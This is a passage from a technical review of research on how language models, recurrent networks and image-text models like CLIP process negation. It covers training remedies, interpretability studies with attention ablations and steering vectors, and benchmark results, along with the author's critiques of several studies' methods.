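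The benefit carried over unevenly to inference with negation. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on a small dataset, but by only 1.8 and 0.3 points on two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the long training on the large datasets overwrote what BERT had learned. A network can also satisfy the penalty without learning the meaning of "not", by avoiding the word that filled the same place in the preceding sentence.

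Training on labelled examples gives larger gains on the same kind of test. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna on 268,505 of their sentences, and its accuracy on sentences about other words rose from 57.8% to 95.7%. When trained only on affirmative sentences, it got about 94% of the negated ones wrong, as if "not" weren't there. Training on just one of their 11 sentence patterns didn't transfer reliably to the others, and the researchers conclude that the model hadn't learned negation in general.

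Their results do show some transfer between kinds of negation. A model trained on affirmative sentences and sentences with phrases like "in no context" correctly classified 94.9% of sentences with a negated verb. When the training data had negated verbs instead of those phrases, the model correctly classified 79.5% of sentences with the phrases. As with Moisio and colleagues' noun phrases, the range of constructions in the training data seems to matter as well as the number of examples.

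Prompting takes less computation but improves scores less. Truong and colleagues' negation prompt raised InstructGPT's scores by three to nine points on five tests and lowered them by seven on the sixth. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tried prompts that warn the model about negation or assign it a persona. The largest gain on negated sentences with distractors, such as one saying that bills are never part of human bodies, was 25.1 points, but the largest overall gain was only 3.2. Judging from the published scores, such sentences make up about 30% of García-Ferrero and colleagues' data, so a gain of 25 points on them should raise the overall score by seven or eight. Unless the two largest gains come from different models, the prompts must have made answers to other sentences worse. A warning about negation may partly replace a tendency to answer "false" with a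 tendency to answer "true".

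## How networks compute negation internally

If a network only adds up the effects of individual words, the effect of "not bad" is the effect of "not" plus the effect of "bad". Any difference between the phrase's effect and that sum has to come from how the network combines the two words. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) measured that difference inside an LSTM that classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy.

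Their method splits the network's running summary h, after each word, into two parts:

h = β + γ

The first part, β, comes only from a chosen phrase, and γ covers everything that involves other words. The gates of an LSTM multiply numbers that depend on the current word by numbers that depend on earlier words. Multiplying out such a product gives a sum of terms. Terms that depend on the phrase alone go into β, and mixed terms go into γ. After the last word, the network's classifier turns β into a score for the phrase, and the effect of combining the words is

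interaction = score("not bad") − score("not") − score("bad").

The interaction between a negation and the words it negates is always zero in a weighted bag of words, and in a network that treats "not" only as a mildly unpleasant word. Murdoch and colleagues calculated this interaction in an LSTM for negated phrases in the treebank's training data. Phrases like "isn't a bad film" had clearly different interactions from phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both kinds lay towards the extremes of all the interactions between words, so the LSTM had learned something about negation that addition can't produce.

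The scores don't isolate a phrase as cleanly as intended. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that β still depends on the surrounding words wherever the network squashes a sum. If y comes from the phrase and c from the rest of the sentence, the phrase's share of tanh(y + c) is

½ [tanh(y) + tanh(y + c) − tanh(c)].

With y = 1, this share is 0.76 when c is 0 but 0.40 when c is 2. Jin and colleagues average over many sampled contexts instead. Their objection is a reason to trust individual scores less, but context alone is unlikely to explain a clear contrast across many phrases.

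### A "not" that fades with distance

An interaction score shows that a network combines words, but not how. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) worked out how a GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM, does this after training on Yelp reviews. The network stores the sentiment of the text so far as a position along a line in the space of its possible states. "Awesome" moves the state one way along the line, and "awful" moves it the other way. "Not" pushes the state off the line. While the state is off the line, positive words count as less positive or even negative, and negative words count as more positive. The state then drifts back to the line over the next five to ten words.

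A modifier changes a word's effect by roughly the sideways displacement multiplied by a number specific to that word. One such product accounts for 83% of the variation in how modifiers change the network's response to words, and three account for 98%. The 2013 tensor network had such products deliberately built into its composition function. The GRU's gates also multiply, but nobody designed them for negation. A recurrent network without gates showed little of the effect.

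When the researchers removed the sideways displacement at every step, "not" and "extremely" no longer changed the effect of later words, but the network still added up the sentiment of individual words. They also added this mechanism to a bag-of-words model by letting modifiers change the weights of later words, with an effect that gradually fades. Together with extra weight for the beginning and end of a review, this raised accuracy from 93.6% to 95.6%, close to the GRU's 95.8%.

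This is a learned composition function for nearby words, but it bases scope on distance. On average, one of the two main components of the displacement shrinks by about two thirds every 2.6 words, and the other does so every 4.3 words. In "the acting was not good but the script was brilliant", "brilliant" comes five words after "good", so at those rates "not" would still act on it with 15% to 31% of its original strength, unless "but" cut the effect short.

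### Answers that shift but stay wrong

Transformers don't keep a running summary of the sentence that "not" could shift. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models with about 7 billion weights each and no instruction tuning. It used 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has a positive version, with "indeed" in place of "not", and two fixed answers, here "dog" and "frog". A model is right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other, so guessing would score 50%.

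| Model | Positive prompts correct (%) | Negated prompts correct (%) | Shift in the right direction (%) | Negated prompts correct, late attention off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

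The models did little better than guessing on negated prompts, and some did worse. Yet in over 95% of cases, adding "not" made the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models process negation correctly internally but that another mechanism overrides the result.

A shift in the right direction is a weak standard. If "frog" is 50 times as probable as "dog" after the positive prompt and 40 times as probable after the negated one, the shift counts as correct. Some of the shift may come from "indeed" in the positive prompt, which could make "frog" more likely than a plain "is an amphibian" would. A model could also pass by ignoring "not an amphibian", because "An animal is a" favours "dog" more than the positive prompt does. The high figures therefore show that the models react consistently to "not", but are far from showing that they negate.

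The low accuracy is better supported. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several acceptable answers per prompt, the models still got only 53% to 64% of the negated prompts right. Checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining also suggest a systematic error rather than guessing, because accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. The model may have learned to associate frogs with amphibians before it learned how "not" affects that association.

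### Switching off attention with a sink

To find the overriding mechanism, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in parts of each model. An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on, so it must attend to something. Heads with nothing useful to move tend to put most of their weight on the first token, usually a start marker without meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks keep a model from mixing information from different positions too much. In the six models, the last position of the prompt already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to the first token and itself.

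The ablation forces a head to attend only to those two positions. This stops the head from bringing in information from elsewhere, and it disrupts the model less than setting the head's output to zero would. The sink may not be entirely neutral, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that also process images, cites recent arguments that the sink carries global information that affects the output.

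Zhou and colleagues applied the ablation from a chosen layer to the last. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, and accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. They call the heads responsible "shortcut" heads because they promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian".

The published gains are somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the gain. With late attention removed, about a third of the answers were still wrong on a test with only two options. Accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to normal without late attention, so information about the concept must have reached the last position earlier. This suggests that the removal doesn't help merely by hiding the word "amphibian" from that position. The evidence for a late shortcut is therefore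 fairly good, even though the model still doesn't handle negation well once the shortcut is removed.

### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could raise the probability of animals in general and lower that of amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and other alternatives. Zhou and colleagues call the first mechanism suppression and the second construction, and they looked for both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

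By layer 4 of Llama's 32 layers, a simple classifier applied to the vector at "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt was negated. Attention heads had already moved information about "not" to the word it modifies. Heads around layer 14 then carried information to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Switching off attention in a narrow window around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while doing the same around layer 17 raised it.

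The researchers converted the output of the middle heads directly into scores for words, as if it came from the last layer, to see what those heads carry. When the prompt contained "not gas", the highest-scoring words included "solid". "Not in Asia" gave "America", and "not located near the ocean" gave "inland". Another language model then checked the ten highest-scoring words at each of nine layers. It found at least one word related to "not Y" in over 80% of prompts. It also found words related to Y among the lowest-scoring words in over 30% of prompts, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods but use construction more.

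The examples are convincing, but the comparison of 80% with 30% is less so. Ninety words per prompt give many chances for a match, and the study doesn't report how many matches occur for prompts without "not". The instructions to the checking model also include an example that accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. And the lowest-scoring words may be harder to interpret whatever the model is doing. When the researchers examined later layers by hand for 20 prompts, they found interpretable components that promote suitable answers for eight of the prompts, but the words those components pushed down mostly made no sense.

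Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, also traced negation to a few heads in the middle of a much smaller model. But switching off those heads moved their measure of negation in one direction on their own sentences and slightly in the opposite direction on an outside test. The measure also counts it as a failure when "not" makes a word less likely, which is often the right response. The result is better evidence for where the model processes negation than for what the heads do.

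### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested negation on a far larger scale. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks about facts, invented worlds and pictures. This gave 105,048 pairs of ordinary and negated questions, half of which they reserved for testing. A model first had to answer the ordinary question correctly, for example with "Madrid" for the capital of Spain. They then checked whether it gave the same answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

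| Model | Ordinary questions correct (%) | Same answer repeated after negation (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
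| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, except for Llama and OLMo, whose figures are averages over the four benchmarks without pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer about half the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so two-fifths of the time. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

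The open models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it, though the strength of this link varied between models. If confidence helped a model exclude the original answer, it should have made repetition less common. Repetition was also more common when the original answer was the model's most frequent answer to negated questions of that type. This second finding is partly circular, because repeating an answer makes it more likely to be the model's most frequent one.

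These questions are so odd that a model could take "not" as a typo. Someone who types "What is not the capital of Spain?" may well have meant "now", since few people need to know a city that isn't the capital. The researchers had a model filter the questions, but told it to judge grammar and ignore whether anyone would naturally ask them. They didn't have people answer the questions. The link with confidence also fits this reading, since the more obvious the answer, the more likely the question contains a mistake.

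The appendix gives the judging model's full instructions but not the tested models' instructions or reasoning settings, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before they answered. The repetition rates are therefore best read as describing how models respond to strange questions under one unspecified set-up, not as estimating how often these models misunderstand "not" in ordinary use.

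### From "not" to another answer

This problem affects the internal analysis less, because that analysis mostly covers cases where the model did give a suitable alternative. Yoon and colleagues focused on Gemma 3 12B and traced the effect of "not" by swapping parts of the network's activity between the ordinary question and the negated one.

"Not" has almost no direct effect on the last position. Information about it goes first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. From there and from other words, it reaches the last position in layers 22 to 25. At that point, the change that "not" makes to the network's vector is much the same for every question. Individual changes had an average similarity of 0.85 to the mean change, where 1 means the same direction. So the vector for a negated question is roughly the vector for the ordinary question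 plus a fixed "negation" vector d:

v("What is not the capital of Spain?") ≈ v("What is the capital of Spain?") + d.

Subtracting d made the model return to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The effect varied across models. In the main comparison, subtraction raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5, and it had no effect in Llama 3.1. In a further test, subtracting d at another layer of Llama for each word of the answer did move the model's preferences part of the way back.

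The vector d contains no particular alternative, so later layers have to produce one. Three changes contribute to this:

- **Weaker retrieval of the original answer.** Some attention heads normally draw on "Spain" to bring up "Madrid". One of them gave the words that identify the answer 36.3% of its attention in ordinary questions and 8.6% in negated ones.
- **Stronger retrieval of the category.** Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general.
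- **Promotion of a favoured alternative.** Certain neurons in the layers between the attention heads raise particular candidates, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same candidates within a category whatever the original answer was.

Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the ordinary question moved the model's preference between the two answers 35% of the way back, compared with 2% for random sets of the same size. The heads and neurons clearly matter, but most of the effect of "not" must also pass through other parts.

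The parts' roles are less clear-cut than the list suggests. Resetting only what the first head takes from "Spain" changed the preference by just 0.8%. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" greatly lowered the probability of the original answer, but also lowered that of the alternative. These neurons evidently suppress at least as much as they promote.

When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes were smaller. The head's attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the neurons' response corrected about 41% of these failures, whereas removing what five retrieval heads took from the answer words corrected only 5%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction was too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. However, they didn't find in any of four models that the selected heads supported the original answer more in failures, so the link with confidence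 remains unexplained.

### Training for a stronger correction

Their remedy is to amplify the change the model already makes. If L is the list of raw scores that the network gives to possible next words after the ordinary question, and L′ the list after the negated one, training aims for

target = L + β(L′ − L).

The factor β is the smallest value, no lower than 1, that puts some other word ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led its nearest rival. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. "Madrid" led by 4, so "Paris" has to end up ahead by 4. A β of about 2.7 does this, giving "Madrid" 4.7 and "Paris" 8.7. A larger original lead requires a larger correction. A second part of the training keeps answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

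Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one factual benchmark, PopQA, and compared the results with those of three standard methods. Fine-tuning trains the model to give a specific alternative answer borrowed from a similar question. Unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, as Hosseini and colleagues had done with BERT. Preference training raises the probability of the borrowed alternative relative to the original answer. Variety in the table is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category.

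| Training | Answer changed, PopQA (%) | Answer changed, five other benchmarks (%) | Right kind of answer, five others (%) | Variety, five others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Amplified change | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preference | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Only the new method improves the first two columns without worsening any of the others. Average performance on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. The improvement also carries over to questions about invented people and to pictures, further than it did with most earlier training on negation.

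It is harder to tell whether the model learned negation. Any different answer of the right kind counts as correct in these questions, so a model can succeed by learning to give one whenever "not" appears. The test has no double negations and no sentences in which "not" applies to something else. A breakdown of the results also shows lower rates of change after training: 67% when the original answer differs from the model's favourite and 40% when they are the same. No weighted average of these rates can reach the 85% and 97% in the table, so Yoon and colleagues must have selected or weighted the cases differently.

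### Two explanations of the same failure

Both studies find that information about "not" first reaches other words in the question, then arrives at the last position in the middle layers. Both also find that suppression and promotion occur together. Zhou and colleagues attribute models' failures to separate attention heads that override a correct result, whereas Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is too weak or favours the wrong candidate.

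The two explanations may partly describe the same events. A head that still brings up "Madrid" after "not" is a shortcut head in one account and a retrieval head that isn't suppressed enough in the other. Yoon and colleagues corrected only 5% of failures by removing the contributions of five such heads, which counts against blaming retrieval heads alone. But Zhou and colleagues made a much larger intervention by switching off all the attention in the late layers, and neither group tried its ablation on the other's questions.

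The tasks may also explain why one group found constructed meanings and the other found favoured answers. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, so a model can construct a definite meaning from it, whereas "not Madrid" leaves every other city, and the question gives no reason to choose a particular one. Zhou and colleagues also studied models without instruction tuning, while Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models.

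Research on instructions to avoid a subject supports the idea of competing mechanisms. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that when a prompt includes the instruction "do not mention X", early layers suppress X while a few attention heads in the middle layers amplify it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a forbidden concept is harder to recover from a model's internal vectors than one the prompt simply mentions, but far easier than one absent from the prompt. Being able to recover the concept needn't indicate a fault, since a representation of "not X" has to keep some information about X.

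### Whether either mechanism composes

A composition function for "What is not the capital of Spain?" would use the answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" to decide what to exclude. The mechanism in Gemma doesn't reliably do this. If it promotes Paris by default, it can produce a correct answer for Spain, but for France it promotes the city it should exclude.

The mechanism generalises beyond memorised phrases. The same vector d appears with cities, sports and people's names. One of the benchmarks consists of questions about invented families, such as "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?", which cannot have appeared in any model's training text. Models changed their answers to 27% to 70% of these questions, about as often as for real facts. So "not" works as a general but crude operation on questions, which roughly favours answers of the same kind, especially the model's default,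 and makes the original answer less likely.

Construction, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, is closer to a composition function because its result depends on Y. But "solid" and "inland" are familiar opposites of "gas" and "near the ocean", and a model may have learned such pairs one by one. Testing this would require defining new concepts in the prompt and having the model work out their opposites, which neither study does.

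The best evidence that a transformer computes what "not" does to a statement comes from true and false sentences about cities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier on Llama 3.1's internal vectors to separate true statements like "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones. When they applied it to negated statements, it got almost all of them backwards in layers 4 to 10, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The vectors in these layers apparently record whether the city and country match. From the middle layers on, the classifier was right about negated statements too.

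The truth of these sentences depends on whether the city and country match and on whether the sentence contains "not". No weighted sum of those two facts gives the right answer in all four cases, for the same reason that a weighted bag of words fails on "not good" and "not bad". The network must therefore have combined the two facts between the early and middle layers, much as a composition function would reverse the truth value of the negated statement. However, the sentences are simple, each with one "not" and one well-known fact, and the classifier shows only that the information is present. Llama 3.1 also had information about "not" in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, but got half of them wrong.

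## Image-text models and captions that say "no"

Networks that match text with pictures show the same gap between having information about "no" and using it. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many image search and generation systems build on it.

### Matching a picture with a caption

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image I into a vector f(I), and the other turns a text t into a vector g(t) with the same number of entries. Neither network has access to the other's input. The match between the two is

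s(I, t) = f(I) · g(t) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(t)‖),

the dot product of the vectors after scaling each to length 1.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first for dogs and the second for beaches. A photo of an empty beach is (0, 1), and a photo of a dog on a beach is (0.71, 0.71). A text network that ignores "no" gives "a beach with no dog" the vector (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0.71 with the empty beach and 1.00 with the dog. Changing the caption's vector to (0, 1), with a zero for dogs, ranks the photos correctly, with 1.00 for the empty beach and 0.71 for the dog. A negative number for dogs, as in (−0.45, 0.89), widens the gap, with 0.89 for the empty beach and 0.31 for the dog. The phrase "no dog" alone doesn't mention beaches, so its vector would have to be (−1, 0), which gives all dog-free photos the same score.

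So a dot product can handle simple absence, provided that the text network learns to remove or reverse the number for the right object. CLIP's training gives it little reason to. Training takes a large batch of images with their captions and asks which image belongs to each caption. The error for a caption is

−log(exp(k · s(right image)) / Σ exp(k · s(each image))),

where k is a scale, and the same formula applies in the other direction, from images to captions. Let k be 10, and let the batch contain the empty beach and three unrelated photos that score 0. The text vector that ignores "no" then gives the right photo a probability of 99.7%, so there is almost no error left to correct. If the batch also contained the dog on the beach, that probability would drop to 5%.

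*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) points out that such close pairs seldom occur in the same batch. Captions also mostly describe what a picture shows. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation.

### Captions as bags of words

The same argument applies to word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search tests, and most models did only slightly worse. A model can therefore do well at the task CLIP is trained on without using word order.

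The ARO benchmark tests sensitivity to word order directly, with over 50,000 cases. For each picture, a model chooses between two captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 62% when the captions swapped the properties of two objects, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. The description "bag of words" fits some models less well. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 88% on properties, though only 56% on verbs.

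CLIP's image and text vectors apparently both encode which property belongs to which object, but in forms that don't match. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP pictures of two objects, and it chose the right caption over one with the properties swapped 50% to 56% of the time. Yet a simple classifier given only the image vector could name the property of a given object 95% to 99% of the time, and one given only the text vector was right at least 99% of the time. The test combinations were new to the classifiers, which would have scored 12% to 25% by guessing. Multiplying the text vectors by a single matrix, trained on captions with swapped properties, improved the matching between images and captions.

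The evidence is stronger for images than for text. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the properties present, and the classifiers still scored 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors. So a classifier can score high on text vectors even when the encoder's training did not reward linking properties to objects. The study also does not cover negation.

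### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,239 examples from photos, videos, chest X-rays and generated images. Most questions appear twice, once in a fixed wording and once in a language model's paraphrase. In one task, the model searches for a picture that matches a description such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it chooses among four descriptions of a picture, which may say that one object is present, that one is absent, or both.

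On photos from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when it was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negated. Guessing would score 25%, so 3% points to a systematic error. For a photo of a person with no fork in sight, "This image does not include a fork" is true and "This image does not include a person" is false. A model that ignores "not" matches "person" to the photo and picks the false description. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias.

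CLIP's overall accuracy on another set of photos, COCO, was 39%, the highest of the five CLIP models they compared. Increasing the image network from 86 million to 632 million weights didn't help. But their appendix lists CLIP at 16% on COCO and has the largest model ahead on two of three datasets. Later measurements agree better with the main text. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, got 39.3% for the same CLIP model, 38.0% for a larger one from OpenAI and 25% to 30% for five other newer or larger models.

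Two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, also did worse with negation. On chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP scored 15.8 points lower and CONCH 33.2 points lower when choosing between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity" than when choosing between two conditions. CONCH was designed for pathology, so chest X-rays are an unusual test for it, but the questions without negation used them too.

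### Training on millions of negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues then had a language model write about 70 million new captions, many mentioning absent objects, for roughly 10 million images. They used these to further train both CLIP and NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained to reject captions with the words rearranged. The search column gives the percentage of negated queries that returned the labelled picture in the first five results. Both columns are for COCO.

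| Model | Further training | Search with negation (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | Ordinary captions | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP | Negated captions | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP | Negated captions and multiple choice | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | None | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP | Negated captions and multiple choice | 67.0 | 56.2 |

The paper reports the improvement in multiple choice as 28% in the abstract and 40% in the introduction. The 28% matches NegCLIP's gain of 27.6 points. The 40% may come from CLIP's gain of 15.2 points, which is 39% of its starting score.

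The abstract also reports a 10% increase in recall, which matches CLIP's rise from 48.0% to 57.8% on negated searches. But ordinary captions produced two thirds of that rise. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence of learning about negation, since ordinary captions lowered that score. Even so, Pokhrel and colleagues report that the fully trained CLIP still scores only 33% on COCO questions whose correct answer is purely negative.

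### What a search score measures

Sammani and colleagues object to using image search results to judge how well models handle negation. Each query has one labelled picture, and every other result counts as wrong. The COCO dataset has many similar photos, so a search for a clean, empty kitchen "with no person in sight" can return several good matches and still be marked wrong.

They used another model, Qwen3-VL, to judge the results instead. They asked it whether the picture fit the rest of the query and, separately, whether the forbidden object was present. According to the largest judge model, CLIP's first result fit the rest of the query in 47.2% of cases, and it both fit and left out the forbidden object in 40.3% of all cases. The figures were 62.0% and 53.1% for NegCLIP, and 49.9% and 43.8% for the version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had trained on negated captions.

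Dividing the second figure by the first shows that 85% of the otherwise suitable pictures lacked the forbidden object for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for the other model. NegCLIP's large lead therefore came almost entirely from finding suitable scenes more often. The objection doesn't apply to the multiple-choice result of 3%, because those questions have one correct answer and don't depend on which photos are in a collection.

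### Steering along a negation direction

Earlier work found signs that CLIP's text network does process "no". In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) gave CLIP a picture with two captions, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", and it chose the right one about 69% of the time. They traced the effect of "no" by copying activity from the negated sentence into the other one. In the first layers, the effect stays at the word "no". At layer 4 of 12, attention heads move it towards the end of the sentence. They do this equally whether CLIP chooses the right caption or the wrong one.

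Accuracy may be 69% here but only 3% on NegBench because the tests offer different kinds of choices. Both giraffe sentences name the same animal, so even a slight effect of "no" can decide between them. NegBench's options name different objects, and the effect of a matching noun can easily outweigh that of "no". Similarly, "not" often had too small an effect to change the answer in Zhou and colleagues' language models.

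Sammani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a simple classifier at each layer of the text network to separate the originals from the negated versions. For three sizes of CLIP, the layer-4 classifier was at least 99% accurate. But a classifier can do this by detecting a word like "no", without any information about what that word applies to.

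The classifier's weights w define a direction, and steering moves the text network's summary vector h towards it at every layer:

h ← (1 − α)h + α‖h‖ · w/‖w‖.

The best value of α was 0.13. The researchers tested steering with this value on 25,000 photos and 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. According to the largest judge, steering raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 54.3%. The CLIP trained on millions of negated captions scored 53.1%, though the two smaller judges put it slightly ahead of steering. Steering did better by a looser standard, with at least one good picture among the first five results for 98% of queries, compared with 88%.

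Another test used ten queries about unusual objects, such as "a book not made of paper". Steering put a correct picture first for eight queries, plain CLIP for six and the two retrained models for five each. Ten queries are too few to show that retraining harms generalisation.

It is puzzling that one direction can help with every query. If w were added only to the finished text vector t, the score would become roughly

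(t + w) · f(I) = t · f(I) + w · f(I).

The last term is the same for "no dog" and "no cashier", so it can't exclude dogs in one search and cashiers in another. It could only favour certain pictures in general, perhaps emptier ones. Any effect specific to the negated object has to come from later layers that combine the stronger "no" with the noun. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these general and object-specific effects.

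### Splitting the caption in two

Most of the newest remedies leave CLIP as it is and handle "no" outside it. Xiao and colleagues train an add-on to estimate which concept the caption denies, then subtract a share λ of the picture's match with that concept:

score = s(image, caption) − λ · s(image, denied concept).

The add-on was 96.6% accurate on captions like those it had trained on, but only 34.5% accurate on NegBench's COCO questions. That may still be an improvement over CLIP, which scores 16% in the NegBench appendix. The add-on's paper and the appendix give matching figures for NegCLIP, which suggests that their results are comparable.

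The method that Pokhrel and colleagues published in November 2026 does much better. A small parser with about 2 million weights finds the negated part of the caption. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP matches "a kitchen" with the picture, and evidence of a toaster then lowers the score. For "no toaster" alone, the method measures the evidence e for a toaster and reflects it around a reference value c:

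score = 2c − e.

When c is 0.25, "no toaster" scores 0.20 if the evidence for a toaster is 0.30, and 0.32 if the evidence is 0.18. CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.3% to 70.3% when the method scored each option separately, and to 78.7% when it also compared the objects named in all four options. With a version of CLIP trained on other data, Pokhrel and colleagues report 82.4%, while *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), published a month earlier, reports 79.5%.

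Some of this gain comes from the form of the questions. When the evidence about objects came from the wrong picture, the comparing version still got 49% of the purely negative answers right, about twice chance. With eight options instead of four, its accuracy fell to 62.7%, compared with 32.0% for plain CLIP.

The search results support Sammani and colleagues' doubts about the measure. Deleting the negated phrase raised the share of COCO searches with a correct first result from 26.9% to 31.7%. Penalising pictures that showed the excluded object added only another 1.5 points. A system can therefore do well on most of these searches by ignoring what the user wants to exclude.

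Absence of an object is also the easiest kind of negation to handle this way. Knowing whether a picture has a skier or a camera doesn't help to judge whether it shows "a skier not looking at the camera". On 440 expressions that included negated properties, actions and relations, a variant of the method scored 60.7% or 64.1%, depending on the parser, against 58.0% for CLIP. Neither difference was statistically significant.

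In all these methods, people supply the composition function for "no", much as Hu and colleagues supplied a rule for "but". CLIP only has to recognise objects.

### Seven languages

Rules of this kind may also depend on the language. In *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models*, Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) translated NegBench's COCO questions into six languages. They tested three models with and without SpaceVLM, an earlier correction that also separates what a caption affirms from what it denies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CLIP and MultiCLIP, which was trained on many languages.

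| Language | CLIP | MultiCLIP | MultiCLIP with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Spanish | 33.6 | 41.3 | 67.5 |
| Greek | 18.0 | 38.9 | 66.4 |
| Tagalog | 11.8 | 41.6 | 50.6 |
| Chinese | 25.5 | 42.5 | 38.6 |
| Arabic | 15.7 | 40.6 | 34.5 |
| Russian | 20.4 | 43.3 | 36.3 |

CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so its low scores in other languages are weak evidence about negation in particular. MultiCLIP's scores are stronger evidence because they are almost equally poor in every language.

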